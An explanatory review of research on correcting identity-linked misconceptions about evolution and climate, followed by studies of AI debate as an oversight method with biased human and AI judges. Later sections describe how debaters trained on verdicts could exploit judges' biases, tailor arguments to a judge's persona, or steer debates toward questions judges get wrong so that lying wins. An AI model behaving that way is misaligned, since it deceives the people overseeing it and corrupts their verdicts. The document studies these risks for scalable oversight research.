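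The teaching may not have caused even these small differences. In some courses, students disagreed about whether the same instructor had mentioned religious people who accept evolution. Some may have missed the class, and devout students who were already starting to accept evolution may have been more likely to notice the mention. Similarly, students who have just come to accept evolution have little reason to feel that anybody was forcing them to. Aini and colleagues checked recordings and course materials from six instructors, and their judgements about which practices were present matched the majority view of the students 92% of the time. So the students weren't imagining the practices, but this doesn't establish that the practices changed their minds. The instructors had also volunteered, and only about 44% of students completed both surveys, for which they received a little extra credit.

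Bowen, Summersill and colleagues (2022) compared 178 students taking biology online at a religious university with 201 taught in person by the same instructor. Both groups had teaching designed to respect their religion. Understanding and acceptance of evolution rose by similar amounts in the two groups, which suggests that such teaching can work about as well online as in person. Because every student was taught this way, the study can't show how much of the gain the approach caused.

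Test questions about evolution, like the survey question about human origins, may partly measure acceptance, so a rise in scores may not mean that students understand more. A religious student who already knew the right answer might mark it false in September and true in December without learning anything new about biology. *Conflation between knowledge and acceptance may contribute to the knowledge gap* (2026) tests the effect of adding "According to science" to such questions.

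The last survey in most of these studies also came soon after the teaching ended, so the results don't show what Ruth would say after a summer at home, when she might have forgotten the religious scientists and heard her pastor preach on Genesis.

### Weighing two explanations of climate change

Researchers on climate teaching have concentrated less on religion and more on how students judge evidence. Lombardi, Sinatra and Nussbaum (2013), in *Plausibility reappraisals and shifts in middle school students' climate change conceptions*, tested a diagram that sets two explanations of warming beside several pieces of evidence. Students draw an arrow from each piece of evidence to each explanation. The type of arrow shows whether the evidence supports the explanation, strongly supports it, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it. They then write down their reasons for some of the links. A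 student might complete one like this:

| Evidence | Human activity is the cause | A stronger Sun is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth's surface has warmed | supports | supports |
| Greenhouse gases have increased as people burned more fuel | strongly supports | nothing to do with it |
| Solar activity has fallen since the 1970s | nothing to do with it | contradicts |
| Before factories existed, temperatures rose and fell with solar activity | nothing to do with it | supports |

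The first row fits both explanations, so it can't help the student choose between them. The last row shows why it was reasonable for her to blame the Sun, and the third shows why that reasoning no longer holds. A refutation text could make the same points, but here she has to work out for herself what each fact implies.

Students rated how plausible they found each explanation before and after the lessons. Those who used the diagram moved towards the human explanation and learned more about climate change. They kept these gains six months later, which is a long follow-up for this research. Students who did a different climate activity, which did not ask them to weigh two explanations, showed no comparable change. Because the activities differed, some of the benefit may have come from the facts the students read rather than from drawing arrows.

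Later versions let students build the diagram themselves, choosing two explanations out of three and four pieces of evidence out of eight. Students who evaluated the links more carefully tended to find the scientific explanation more plausible and to know more afterwards, though this may be because stronger students do better on all three measures. The method also depends on teachers presenting the evidence fairly. A teacher who left out the third row of the table could use the same diagram to make the Sun look responsible.

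NCSE's *Climate change misconceptions Venn diagram* distinguishes students' mistakes about the climate, their mistakes about how science works, and their ideological views, and encourages teachers to attend to all three. It points out that science alone can't settle what people should do about climate change. The arrows help most with the facts and with how scientists use them. If a student rejects human-caused warming because her family fears a carbon tax, it might help to tell her that she can accept the science and still oppose the tax.

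### Children who changed their parents' minds

Families can also learn from students. In *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents*, Lawson, Stevenson and colleagues (2019) followed 238 families of middle school students in coastal North Carolina. Some students took lessons about climate change that included interviewing a parent, while a control group did not. Students and parents reported how concerned they were about climate change before and after the lessons.

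Parents whose children had taken the lessons became more concerned than parents in the control group. The effect was strongest among conservative parents and fathers, who had been the least concerned at first. Daughters seemed to influence their parents more than sons did. In large American experiments, by contrast, climate messages have changed the views of Democrats and Republicans by similar small amounts.

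A conservative father may reject a scientist's warning because he suspects a political motive, but he is unlikely to suspect his twelve-year-old daughter of having one. He also cares what she thinks of him, which could make him listen more carefully, or report more concern than he feels because he knows what she has been studying. Conservative parents also had more room to become concerned, which could explain part of the difference between them and liberal parents, but not the difference between them and conservatives in the control group. The study measured concern, not beliefs about causes. Coastal families have particular reason to worry about rising seas, so the study needs repeating with more families elsewhere, but it suggests that family loyalty can help a correction as well as block it.

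Ruth is in a harder position than these children. Her parents already have a firm view of evolution that their church supports, and she risks their disapproval if she talks about the lesson at home. Nobody seems to have tested whether a student like her can change her parents' minds about human origins.

### Should teachers aim for acceptance?

Some educators think teachers should aim only for understanding, because they can fairly mark a student's explanation of natural selection but not her beliefs. On this view, a creationist can earn full marks without giving up creationism, much as a student can explain Buddhism without becoming a Buddhist.

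Aini and colleagues reply that students who don't accept evolution won't use it in their thinking outside the classroom. A nurse who doubts that bacteria evolve, for example, may be careless with antibiotics. This is a good reason to want students to accept natural selection, but a weaker reason to want them to accept human evolution. Students accept small changes within species more readily than human ancestry, and a nurse could take resistant bacteria seriously while believing that God created humans. Others would say that students should accept human evolution because it is true, and that a biology course has failed if they leave thinking otherwise.

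Another argument for concentrating on understanding is practical: acceptance may follow from it. Surveys find that people who know more about evolution are more likely to accept it. Mead, Hejmadi and Hurst (2018) argue that when students respond poorly to evolution lessons, low scientific aptitude is more to blame than psychological conflict. If they are right, these students should also struggle with topics that nobody objects to, and time spent on religion would be better spent on biology. Good teaching can improve understanding. Nehm, Finch and Sbeglia (2022), in *Is Active Learning Enough?*, compared classes that spent from none to about 13% of an evolution unit on misconceptions, and found that understanding improved more where students spent more time on them.

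But understanding evolution better doesn't always go with accepting it more. Barnes, Riley and colleagues (2022) surveyed 202 students at two-year community colleges and 2,288 at universities. At the community colleges, students who understood evolution better were no more likely to accept human evolution. Community college students also saw more conflict between evolution and their religion than university students did. A lesson on reconciling the two can take a day or less, so teachers can include one and spend the rest of the unit on biology.

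"Acceptance" is ambiguous. After interviewing professors for an early thesis, Barnes concluded that professors needed to agree on what the word means before they could realistically use students' religious beliefs in teaching. One professor might want Ruth to believe that humans evolved. Another might be satisfied if she agreed that evolution is the best scientific explanation, which she could do while trusting Genesis more than science.

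Telling students that the decision is theirs may avoid some of this dispute, and it was associated with greater acceptance in the study by Aini and colleagues. But a teacher who says it only to make students more likely to agree isn't being entirely candid. She can honestly tell Ruth that nobody will grade her beliefs, as long as she doesn't imply that the evidence is evenly balanced.

### Is it accurate to call evolution and religion compatible?

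Some critics of religion and some believers object to the message that evolution and religion are compatible. Ferguson and Jensen note that some scientists, including the biologist Jerry Coyne, think science can only progress if students leave religion behind. These scientists might say that a teacher who presents the two as compatible hides a real tension, since natural selection explains apparent design without a designer. A biblical literalist might say that the teacher is presenting a liberal version of Christianity as science.

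Supporters can answer both objections by saying something more precise than "evolution and religion are compatible," which doesn't specify the religion. A teacher who says that many religious scientists accept evolution is reporting a fact about people, without claiming that their theology is sound. She can also say truthfully that evolution is compatible with belief in a God who works through natural processes and incompatible with the belief that all species appeared within a week.

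Neutrality is harder to achieve in American public schools, because the First Amendment's Establishment Clause restricts government support for religion. In *Lessons for Teaching Evolution*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a reader who sees faith and evolution as compatible still stresses "staying in our lane" in science classrooms. A lecturer at a private religious university can suggest that students read Genesis less literally, as Jensen and colleagues did. A public-school teacher can tell Ruth that churches read Genesis in different ways, but the suggestion that her own church should read it differently would probably have to come from someone in that church.

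## AI debate experiments with judges who already hold a view

A biology student mostly hears one account of human origins, from a teacher who believes it. If she judged an AI debate on the question instead, the better argument might persuade her, or she might side with whichever debater agreed with her pastor. Several experiments have tested debate with judges who already held a view.

### Votes on a debating website

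The earliest evidence comes from debates between people. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes from debate.org, where two users argued in writing and others voted on who had done better. Many users gave their politics and religion on their profiles. Durmus and Cardie took political debates between a liberal and a conservative and tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative voter would give more points.

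Always picking the side that won more often predicted voters' choices correctly 50.9% of the time. Knowing which debater shared the voter's politics raised accuracy to 80.4%. Features of the debaters' language, such as politeness and rhetorical questions, gave only 59.6% accuracy alone and 81.8% when combined with shared politics. Voters who read the same debate disagreed so often that predictions from the text alone could not have been more than about 75% accurate.

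Shared religion was a weaker predictor of which debater had won a voter over. In debates about religion between people of different faiths or none, it was correct 65.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for always picking the more successful side. But for these debates Durmus and Cardie counted only voters who had changed their position, who were presumably less attached to their views than most people.

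Voters could see the debaters' profiles and chose which debates to vote on. A conservative may have voted for a fellow conservative out of loyalty, because she already agreed with the conclusion, or because the argument relied on assumptions she shared. Many of the questions, such as whether preschool is a waste of time, also have no agreed answer, so the votes can't show whether taking sides made people less accurate.

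### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used AI debaters and questions with known answers. They surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges. Half of the judges held mainstream views, and the other half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

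The judges assessed claims drawn from a set of 121 that fact-checkers had compared with scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking germs in the air. A judge first said whether she thought a claim was true and how confident she was. In a debate session, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and she could question either one. In a consultancy session, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers had picked at random. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and the judge could not read the sources herself. At the end she gave her answer and confidence again.

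The table shows the results of 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions as percentages of sessions. The last two rows for sceptics follow from the published totals.

| | Mainstream, debate | Mainstream, consultancy | Sceptics, debate | Sceptics, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 64.2 | 63.4 | 62.0 | 59.3 |
| Right after | 71.1 | 55.9 | 69.0 | 64.3 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15.5 | 15.4 | 17.6 | 19.9 |
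| Changed from right to wrong | 8.6 | 22.9 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The study's headline figures compare judges' accuracy after debate with their accuracy after consultancy. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the latter is not statistically significant. The advantage was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, while sceptics improved somewhat under both methods.

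Debate and consultancy corrected mainstream judges' mistakes equally often, but debate did better overall because these judges abandoned far fewer correct answers. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in 61% of sessions and sceptics in 39%. Perhaps people with mainstream views are more willing to trust a fluent adviser who cites sources, though the study didn't test this.

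According to the published breakdown, mainstream judges ended up agreeing with a consultant arguing for the truth 86% of the time and with one arguing for a falsehood 71% of the time. A system trained on such verdicts would have only a modest incentive to tell the truth. In debate, by contrast, the truthful side won 71% of mainstream judges' verdicts and the false side 29%. Among sceptics, the corresponding figures were 82% and 53% for consultancy and 69% and 31% for debate.

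Consultancy looks better if the only aim is to get answers right and the AI system usually is right. Let c be the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the truth. If judges responded as they did here, a mainstream judge's accuracy would be

0.86c + 0.29(1 − c),

which matches the 71% for debate when c is about 0.74. With a more reliable consultant, she would do better without the debate, because she would mostly be agreeing with something true.

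In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. This made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not more accurate overall. These judges held a prior view about the AI system rather than the subject, and that view could also lead them to accept mistakes.

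Practice and selection could account for some of debate's advantage over consultancy in the COVID-19 study. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The selected judges were right about 63% of the time before the debates, only slightly more often than the full group before consultancy (about 61%), but they may have been better at weighing arguments. The judges' improvement during the debates doesn't depend on the comparison with consultancy, although less thoughtful judges might have improved less.

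Sceptics were no harder to correct than mainstream judges. When a judge began with the wrong answer, debate led to the right one in 46% of sessions for sceptics and 43% for mainstream judges. This is encouraging, but the two groups were also almost equally accurate to begin with, which suggests that the claims did not regularly set sceptics' loyalties against the evidence. Some claims did touch on a public dispute, such as one about hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some politicians promoted as a treatment for COVID-19. Others concerned how bats evolved protection from viruses or whether men develop more antibodies than women, and few people's friendships depend on their view of either question.

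The judges' confidence made more difference than their group. Among judges who began wrong, debate corrected 62% of those with low confidence in their answer, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33% of those with high confidence. A confidence rating doesn't show whether a person is confident because she has a lot to lose by being wrong or because she has read a lot on one side.

### Judges of unfamiliar science

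For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose subjects on which people were unlikely to have strong opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten developments in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things). They analysed 507 human judgments from five experiments.

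Each participant first chose between two general beliefs, one true and one false. The false one might be that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. The participant then chose between two more specific statements. One was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The other was that the United States funded research into such flights and gave up when they proved unworkable. Someone who holds the false general belief will naturally prefer the second statement. Roughly half of the participants began with the true general belief and half with the false one.

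In the main debate experiment, 92 people each read one debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again between a true and a false statement. The share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Nineteen people moved from the false statement to the true one, and 4 moved the other way. Accuracy did not improve among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Confidence rose less in the debate group, from 58 to 68.

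The rise in the debate group's accuracy is stronger evidence than its final level of 57.6%. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 people the margin of error is about 10 points, so the judges may not have ended up better than chance. The debate group started about 10 points below the consultancy group and finished about 9 points above it, but with groups of this size the final difference could be due to chance.

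People who began with the false general belief gained more (from 20% to 44%) than people who began with the true one (from 62% to 70%) because they had more mistakes to correct. The two groups corrected those mistakes at similar rates. Of the people who began with the false specific statement, 13 of 36 in the first group (36%) and 6 of 18 in the second (33%) changed to the true one. Having a broader misconception apparently did not make a specific mistake much harder to fix, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a difference.

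A good debate on one statement should also change people's answers about related statements. For example, someone who learns that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights should also expect that other statements presupposing such aircraft are true. In a separate experiment, 89 people read a debate on one statement and then judged a different one on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who judged the statement they had just read about. But this was not significantly better than chance, so it is weak evidence that the debates revised the underlying belief.

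### Voting and discussion

Afterwards, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident members raised the second figure to 65.3%.

Majority voting helped about as much as probability theory would predict. If each of three judges is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

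p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

In the three experiments that supplied the groups, about 59% of individuals were right after reading a debate. For p = 0.59, the formula gives 63%. Most of the rise from 43.1% to 62.5% therefore came from the debates, and only a few points came from the voting.

The result also depended on what the group's members believed at the start. Groups in which most members began with the true general belief went from 67% to 83%. Groups in which most began with the false one went from 19% to 42%, so the majority was still usually wrong. The members' errors were correlated because they shared a mistaken belief, even though nobody had chosen them for their loyalties.

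Discussion after the debate made people more confident but not more accurate. In one experiment, people who had read a debate talked it over online in small groups for up to ten minutes. The share who were right went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

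### AI models as stand-ins for judges with beliefs

Both studies also tested AI models as judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each human judge's age, education, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs and had it judge the same claims. These persona-based judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate when the debaters knew the persona, and 77.3% when they did not. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

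Higher accuracy is desirable in a judge, but it makes the persona-based judges less faithful stand-ins for these people, who were right about 70% of the time. A faithful imitation would have matched that accuracy and made the same mistakes. In debates, the persona-based judges gave the same verdict as the corresponding person 66% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o without a persona, which agreed 68% of the time. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. In consultancy, the personas raised GPT-4o's agreement with its human counterparts from 52% to 65%.

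Rahman and colleagues also tested 184 claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. A lone consultant improved the judges' accuracy when the consultant was right and sharply reduced it when the consultant was wrong, while debate gave steadier results. Because no people took part, the results are weak evidence of how climate sceptics would judge such debates.

Carro and colleagues used instructions to give AI judges true or false general beliefs. The next table shows the percentage of specific statements that five of these judges got right before and after reading a debate.

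| AI judge | Given the true belief | Given the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91 → 93 | 13 → 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86 → 99 | 17 → 6 |
| GPT-4o | 90 → 95 | 18 → 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 → 100 | 6 → 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 → 100 | 4 → 20 |

AI judges with false beliefs moved further from the truth after a debate showed them a true and a false case side by side. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both did so, although the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was small enough to be chance. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 45% to 14%. People with false general beliefs moved toward the truth, from 20% to 44%.

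It isn't clear that these models held beliefs the way people do. Their instructions were to answer from an assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may have been following the first instruction without weighing the arguments. The models' answers also fit their assigned beliefs more closely than people's answers fit their own. Before any debate, answers to specific questions matched the general belief 87% of the time for the models and 67% for people.

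Human judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all human judges. But copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so keeping only their most confident verdicts would have kept the least accurate ones.

Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When two out of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had the false belief, their majority vote was right 12% of the time both before and after the debate. Requiring the three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%, and judges in the minority gave in about ten times as often as judges in the majority. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed different companies' models and gave each one a different persona. The experiment changed the models and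 the personas together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

Without a persona or an assigned belief, AI models don't seem to react to political cues as people do. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) used ten models to repeat four studies of politically motivated reasoning, originally done with 8,558 people. In one original study, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party about an energy law. None of the models closely matched the human pattern in any of the four studies, and several refused to give an opinion so often that they had to be left out of some comparisons. Most of the models were small or old, but the results are still a good reason not to assume that an AI judge will share a human judge's weaknesses. Pate and colleagues also cite studies in which models with personas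 did show biases resembling motivated reasoning.

An AI judge with a persona can still help researchers find faults in a debate method before they test it on people. If debate fails to correct the judge, the method may have a problem. Researchers still need to test people if debate succeeds, because the model may already have been able to produce the right answer. GPT-5.2, for example, answered correctly about 85% of the time before the debates when it had no assigned belief.

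### Prior belief or identity?

Both human experiments found that debate corrected more mistakes than it caused, and neither found that people with false general beliefs were immune to it. Accuracy rose by 7 points in the experiment on COVID-19, a politically charged subject on which people had heard years of argument. It rose by 16 points in the experiment on unfamiliar science, which included topics such as exoplanets that few people's groups care about. Group identity may not explain this difference, because the judges of unfamiliar science started much lower and had more room to improve, and the two experiments also used different debaters, claims and procedures.

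Neither experiment separated identity from prior belief. A strong prior belief can produce a wrong verdict even when the judge has no wish to reach it. By Bayes' rule,

odds on the true answer after the debate = odds before × L,

where L is how strongly the debate favours the true answer. Say that L is 3 for everyone. A judge with no opinion goes from even odds to 3 to 1 and picks the true answer. A judge who gave the true answer a 20% chance goes from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%, and picks the false one. Both judges gave the arguments exactly the same weight.

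Identity-protective cognition would make L depend on which answer the judge wanted. To look for this, researchers could compare mainstream and sceptical judges who began equally confident in the same answer, on claims where the true answer suits one group and embarrasses the other. If the embarrassed group moved less, prior belief about the claim could not fully explain the difference. That group might still distrust the sources the debaters cited, so the researchers would also need to measure trust beforehand. Averages over all the COVID-19 claims can't show this effect, because they combine claims that would embarrass sceptics with claims that nobody minds.

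As in most correction experiments, the participants also risked little by changing their minds, because they worked online and mostly gave their verdicts alone. An anonymous judge hired to train an AI system would risk about as little, but the results may not apply to someone who expects her community to see her verdicts.

Neither study trained the debaters on the judges' verdicts, and the debaters didn't know their human judges' beliefs. Training on verdicts could still teach debaters which appeals work. In the COVID-19 debates, GPT-4o mostly cited evidence against the other side's case, and it rarely told stories or tried to build rapport.

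Some evidence suggests that such training could find weaknesses. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that changes in presentation alone shifted human verdicts by about 8.6 percentage points. AI debaters can also adapt to a judge's views without special training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models tended to defend the position that suited the judge's persona rather than the one that matched their own earlier answers. Both human experiments assigned each debater a side, so a debater couldn't choose the answer that suited the judge, but it could still make whichever argument for its assigned answer the judge most wanted to hear.

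## Choosing questions and judges for debate training

In the experiments on judges with prior beliefs, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. When debaters are trained on verdicts, the choice of questions and judges affects what they learn to argue. No published study appears to have trained debaters on questions tied to group identity, so any advice about doing so has to rely on results from other settings and on reasoning about whether those results apply.

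### How training magnifies a judge's weaknesses

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell describe two kinds of biased judge. One is willing to correct her bias when somebody points it out. Debaters can win by pointing it out, so training makes the judge's verdicts better than those she would reach alone. The other judge accepts misleading evidence for what she already believes and ignores explanations of what is wrong with it. Debaters win by giving her more such evidence, so training makes them good at finding it.

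Irving and Askell say it is only an intuition that debate should work above some threshold of judge ability, and they note that the threshold could differ between questions. Ruth might be well above it for a debate about bridge design and below it for one about human origins.

They also distinguish whether honest debaters usually win from whether the winning strategy is honest. Honesty may win among beginners only because nobody has practised lying, so the improvement in accuracy on COVID-19 claims doesn't show which strategy would win after training.

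The best evidence on training comes from mathematics. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the AI judge stayed the same while the solver and critic kept learning, so they could learn to exploit any mistake the judge made repeatedly. The reward was the average of eight votes from the same judge, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the judge makes all eight times. Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. With a weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes sooner, although an extra round of debate made up for this.

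Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. They limited critiques to 150 words, which stopped the critic from winning by length but also left it less room to explain a subtle error. A word limit would do little against appeals to identity, because a debater can mention Ruth's pastor in half a sentence.

Trained debaters can also influence which questions the judge has to answer. A debate about a city's flood defences might end up depending on whether humans are warming the planet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, considers this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of the questions people normally ask. If debaters learn to make half of their debates depend on that 1%, judges could get half of the debates wrong despite their usual accuracy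 of 99%.

UK AISI suggests letting the opposing debater overrule the judge on a small, fixed share of possible questions. A debater could then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors by the judge. The proposal is still theoretical, and the share is hard to set when nobody can check how often judges are wrong.

### What makes a good test question

Irving and Askell list nine properties that questions for debate experiments should have. The researchers must know the true answer, but the judge must not, and the false answer has to be plausible. The debaters should know more than the judge but be unable to fully prove their case in the time allowed. The judge needs some facts she can check, and cues such as a debater's tone of voice should not give a lie away. There should be enough questions and participants for reliable statistics. Ideally, the questions also resemble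 real tasks. The ninth property, that the questions test a known bias, is optional.

Questions about evolution and climate change test a known bias, and scientists know many of the answers. However, judges often feel sure of the answer before the debate starts. Narrower questions can help. A judge with a firm view on whether humans evolved probably has none on whether humans and chimpanzees share the same broken gene for making vitamin C. The two species do share it, and biologists explain this by common ancestry.

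Rahman and colleagues had an AI model check COVID-19 claims against six requirements based partly on this list, then reviewed the claims by hand. One requirement was that a claim's truth shouldn't change quickly, which also matters for climate records. Questions with concrete evidence may also be easier to judge fairly. When Liu and colleagues sorted judges' written reasons, judges who relied on physical or concrete evidence tended to be right more often. But few judges gave each kind of reason, and some of the debates were easier than others.

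### A model of one judge and eleven

A simple model shows why average accuracy can hide a serious problem. The numbers in it are invented for illustration. Suppose that

log-odds of a correct verdict = 0.8 + 1.2c,

where c is 1 if the true answer is congenial to the judge, −1 if it is uncongenial and 0 if she doesn't care. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A judge who doesn't care is right 69% of the time.

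The table shows how often different judges would be right. Group A and group B are the same size and always want opposite answers, and each judge decides independently.

| Who decides | Truth congenial to group A | Truth uncongenial to group A |
|---|---|---|
| One judge from group A | 88% | 40% |
| Majority of 11 judges from group A | 99.9% | 25% |
| Majority of 11 judges drawn at random from both groups | 84% | 84% |

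If the truth favours each group equally often, a single judge from group A is right 64% of the time on average, and a panel from group A is right 62% of the time. The panel is almost always right on the half of the questions where the truth favours group A, and usually wrong on the other half. A researcher who saw only the averages might think the single judge was fairly good and that adding judges made little difference. When the truth is unwelcome to group A, a debater rewarded by this panel would do better by lying.

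Majority voting raises accuracy when the typical judge is usually right and lowers it when the typical judge is usually wrong. The typical member of the mixed panel is right 64% of the time whichever group the truth favours, and the majority is right 84% of the time. For a panel from group A judging a truth its members don't want to accept, voting lowers accuracy from 40% to 25%. A panel of 101 such judges would be right only about 2% of the time. Irving and Askell point out both effects, which follow from Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem.

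The mixed panel's accuracy depends mostly on the 0.8, which represents the judges' ability apart from their loyalties. If it were zero, opposing loyalties would cancel out and a panel of any size would be right only half the time. Mixing also helps less when loyalties are stronger. If the 1.2 were 3, judges would be right 98% of the time when the truth suited their group and 10% when it didn't, and the mixed panel would be right only about 60% of the time.

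The groups don't have to be exactly equal in size. In the original model, the typical judge is right more than half the time as long as fewer than about 79% of the pool dislike the true answer. Choosing six judges from one group and five from the other, and alternating which group has six, raises accuracy from 84% to about 87% compared with drawing all 11 at random, because it rules out very lopsided panels.

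A bias that both groups share does much more damage. Suppose everyone finds the false answer more intuitive, as most people once did when they believed that the Sun moves round the Earth. If this lowers each judge's log-odds of being right by 1, judges are right 73% of the time when the truth is congenial and 20% when it isn't, or about 46% on average. A mixed panel of 11 is then right about 40% of the time, and a mixed panel of 101 only about 24%.

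Even when the typical judge is usually right, correlated errors limit how much extra judges help. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of panels of AI judges, gives a formula for how much the result of a vote varies:

variance = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ],

where K is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors. If ρ is zero, the variance keeps shrinking as the panel grows. If ρ is 0.3, 11 judges reduce it only as much as about 2.75 independent judges would, and no panel of any size can do better than 3.3. The AI judges in the study shared most of their mistakes. The best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

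The model also assumes that each question has a correct answer, which is the central philosophical commitment of all jury theorems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. There is a correct answer to what is warming the Earth, but there may not be one to whether a country should tax carbon, so a mixed panel's majority on the tax question shows which argument is more popular.

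### Excluding, testing or training

The simplest policy is to keep questions tied to group identity out of training. Judges then can't reward false answers to those questions, and nobody has to ask the judges about their religion or politics. This may also be the best policy for questions about values. Irving and Askell suggest that when a question depends on a disagreement between people, a system can choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or leave people to discuss it further.

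Excluding charged questions from training is less attractive when the questions are factual. People will still ask the finished system about evolution, which it will never have debated in training. Debaters can also bring group loyalties into a neutral question, as in the debate about flood defences. A list of charged questions is hard to keep up to date because new subjects can become charged. Few Americans, for example, had a partisan view of face masks in 2019. Excluding a subject may also look partisan, particularly to people who think the answer is obvious.

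A second policy is to use identity-laden questions only as tests. Researchers choose questions with known answers, run debates on them at several stages of training and never use the verdicts as rewards. If the true answer starts losing more often among judges who find it unwelcome, the researchers can see that something has gone wrong, which they couldn't see from rewards alone.

A good result on the tests may not carry over to harder questions. Scientists settled most of the usable questions long ago, so the answers are probably in the training data of the debaters and any AI judges. People who distrust the scientists will dispute the answer key. The tests also have to include true answers that each group dislikes, or judges could pass just by siding with their own group.

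Another possibility is to train on such questions with panels that include judges from both groups. A debater that flatters one group would then gain some votes and lose others, so it should do better with arguments that persuade both. This is a prediction from the model, not a finding. Debaters might instead exploit a weakness that both groups share, such as a preference for confident prose.

Mixed panels also take a lot of judges' time. Each debate in the COVID-19 study took a judge about 11 minutes, so a panel of 11 would spend about two hours in total on each question. If researchers know the answer to a question, they can reward the debaters for giving it and don't need judges. Training on verdicts is useful when nobody knows the answer, but then nobody can tell whether the panel's biases have cancelled out.

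Researchers would probably be safest training on neutral questions at first and using identity-laden ones only to test whether the debaters had become more misleading. They would add identity-laden questions to training only once mixed panels had done well on test questions that neither the judges nor the debaters had seen.

### Matched pairs

A low score on a charged question may be due to the question's difficulty rather than its charge. Matched pairs help to separate these two causes. Each pair contains a neutral question and a charged one that need the same kind of reasoning, much as the skin-cream and gun-control tables contained the same numbers.

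Irving and Askell discuss a well-known experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, randomly giving each one a name that sounded white or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knew who ought to get each job, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. The same idea could work for debates without an answer key if researchers kept the arguments the same and changed only which political party would benefit from the conclusion.

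In the illustrative model, judges from both groups are right 69% of the time on the neutral question. On the charged question paired with it, the group that likes the true answer is right 88% of the time, and the group that dislikes it is right 40% of the time. If both groups did equally badly on the charged question, it would probably just be harder than the neutral one.

The fall to 40% could still come from prior belief rather than loyalty, so researchers would again need to compare judges who began equally confident in the same answer. It is also better to give each judge only one question from a pair, because someone who has just reasoned correctly about skin cream may notice that the gun-control question is the same puzzle.

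### Three kinds of stake

A judge may have a material stake in the answer, such as a job at a coal company. Her reputation is at stake if people she knows will find out how she voted. Even when neither is at stake, group affiliation can affect her verdict, because she trusts her group's sources or would feel disloyal voting against it. For example, a churchgoer with no financial interest in the question of human origins can't lose friends over an anonymous verdict, but she might still vote for the debater who sounds like her pastor.

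Recusal is a suitable rule for debate judges who have a material stake in the question. Courts already expect judges to step aside when they have a financial interest, and few people would object to the same rule here. Recusal for group affiliation is harder to defend. Nearly everyone belongs to some group with a view on climate change, and the people left to judge might be those who had never thought about it. Excluding only the sceptics would leave a panel that readily accepts any claim that sounds like mainstream science, including exaggerated ones.

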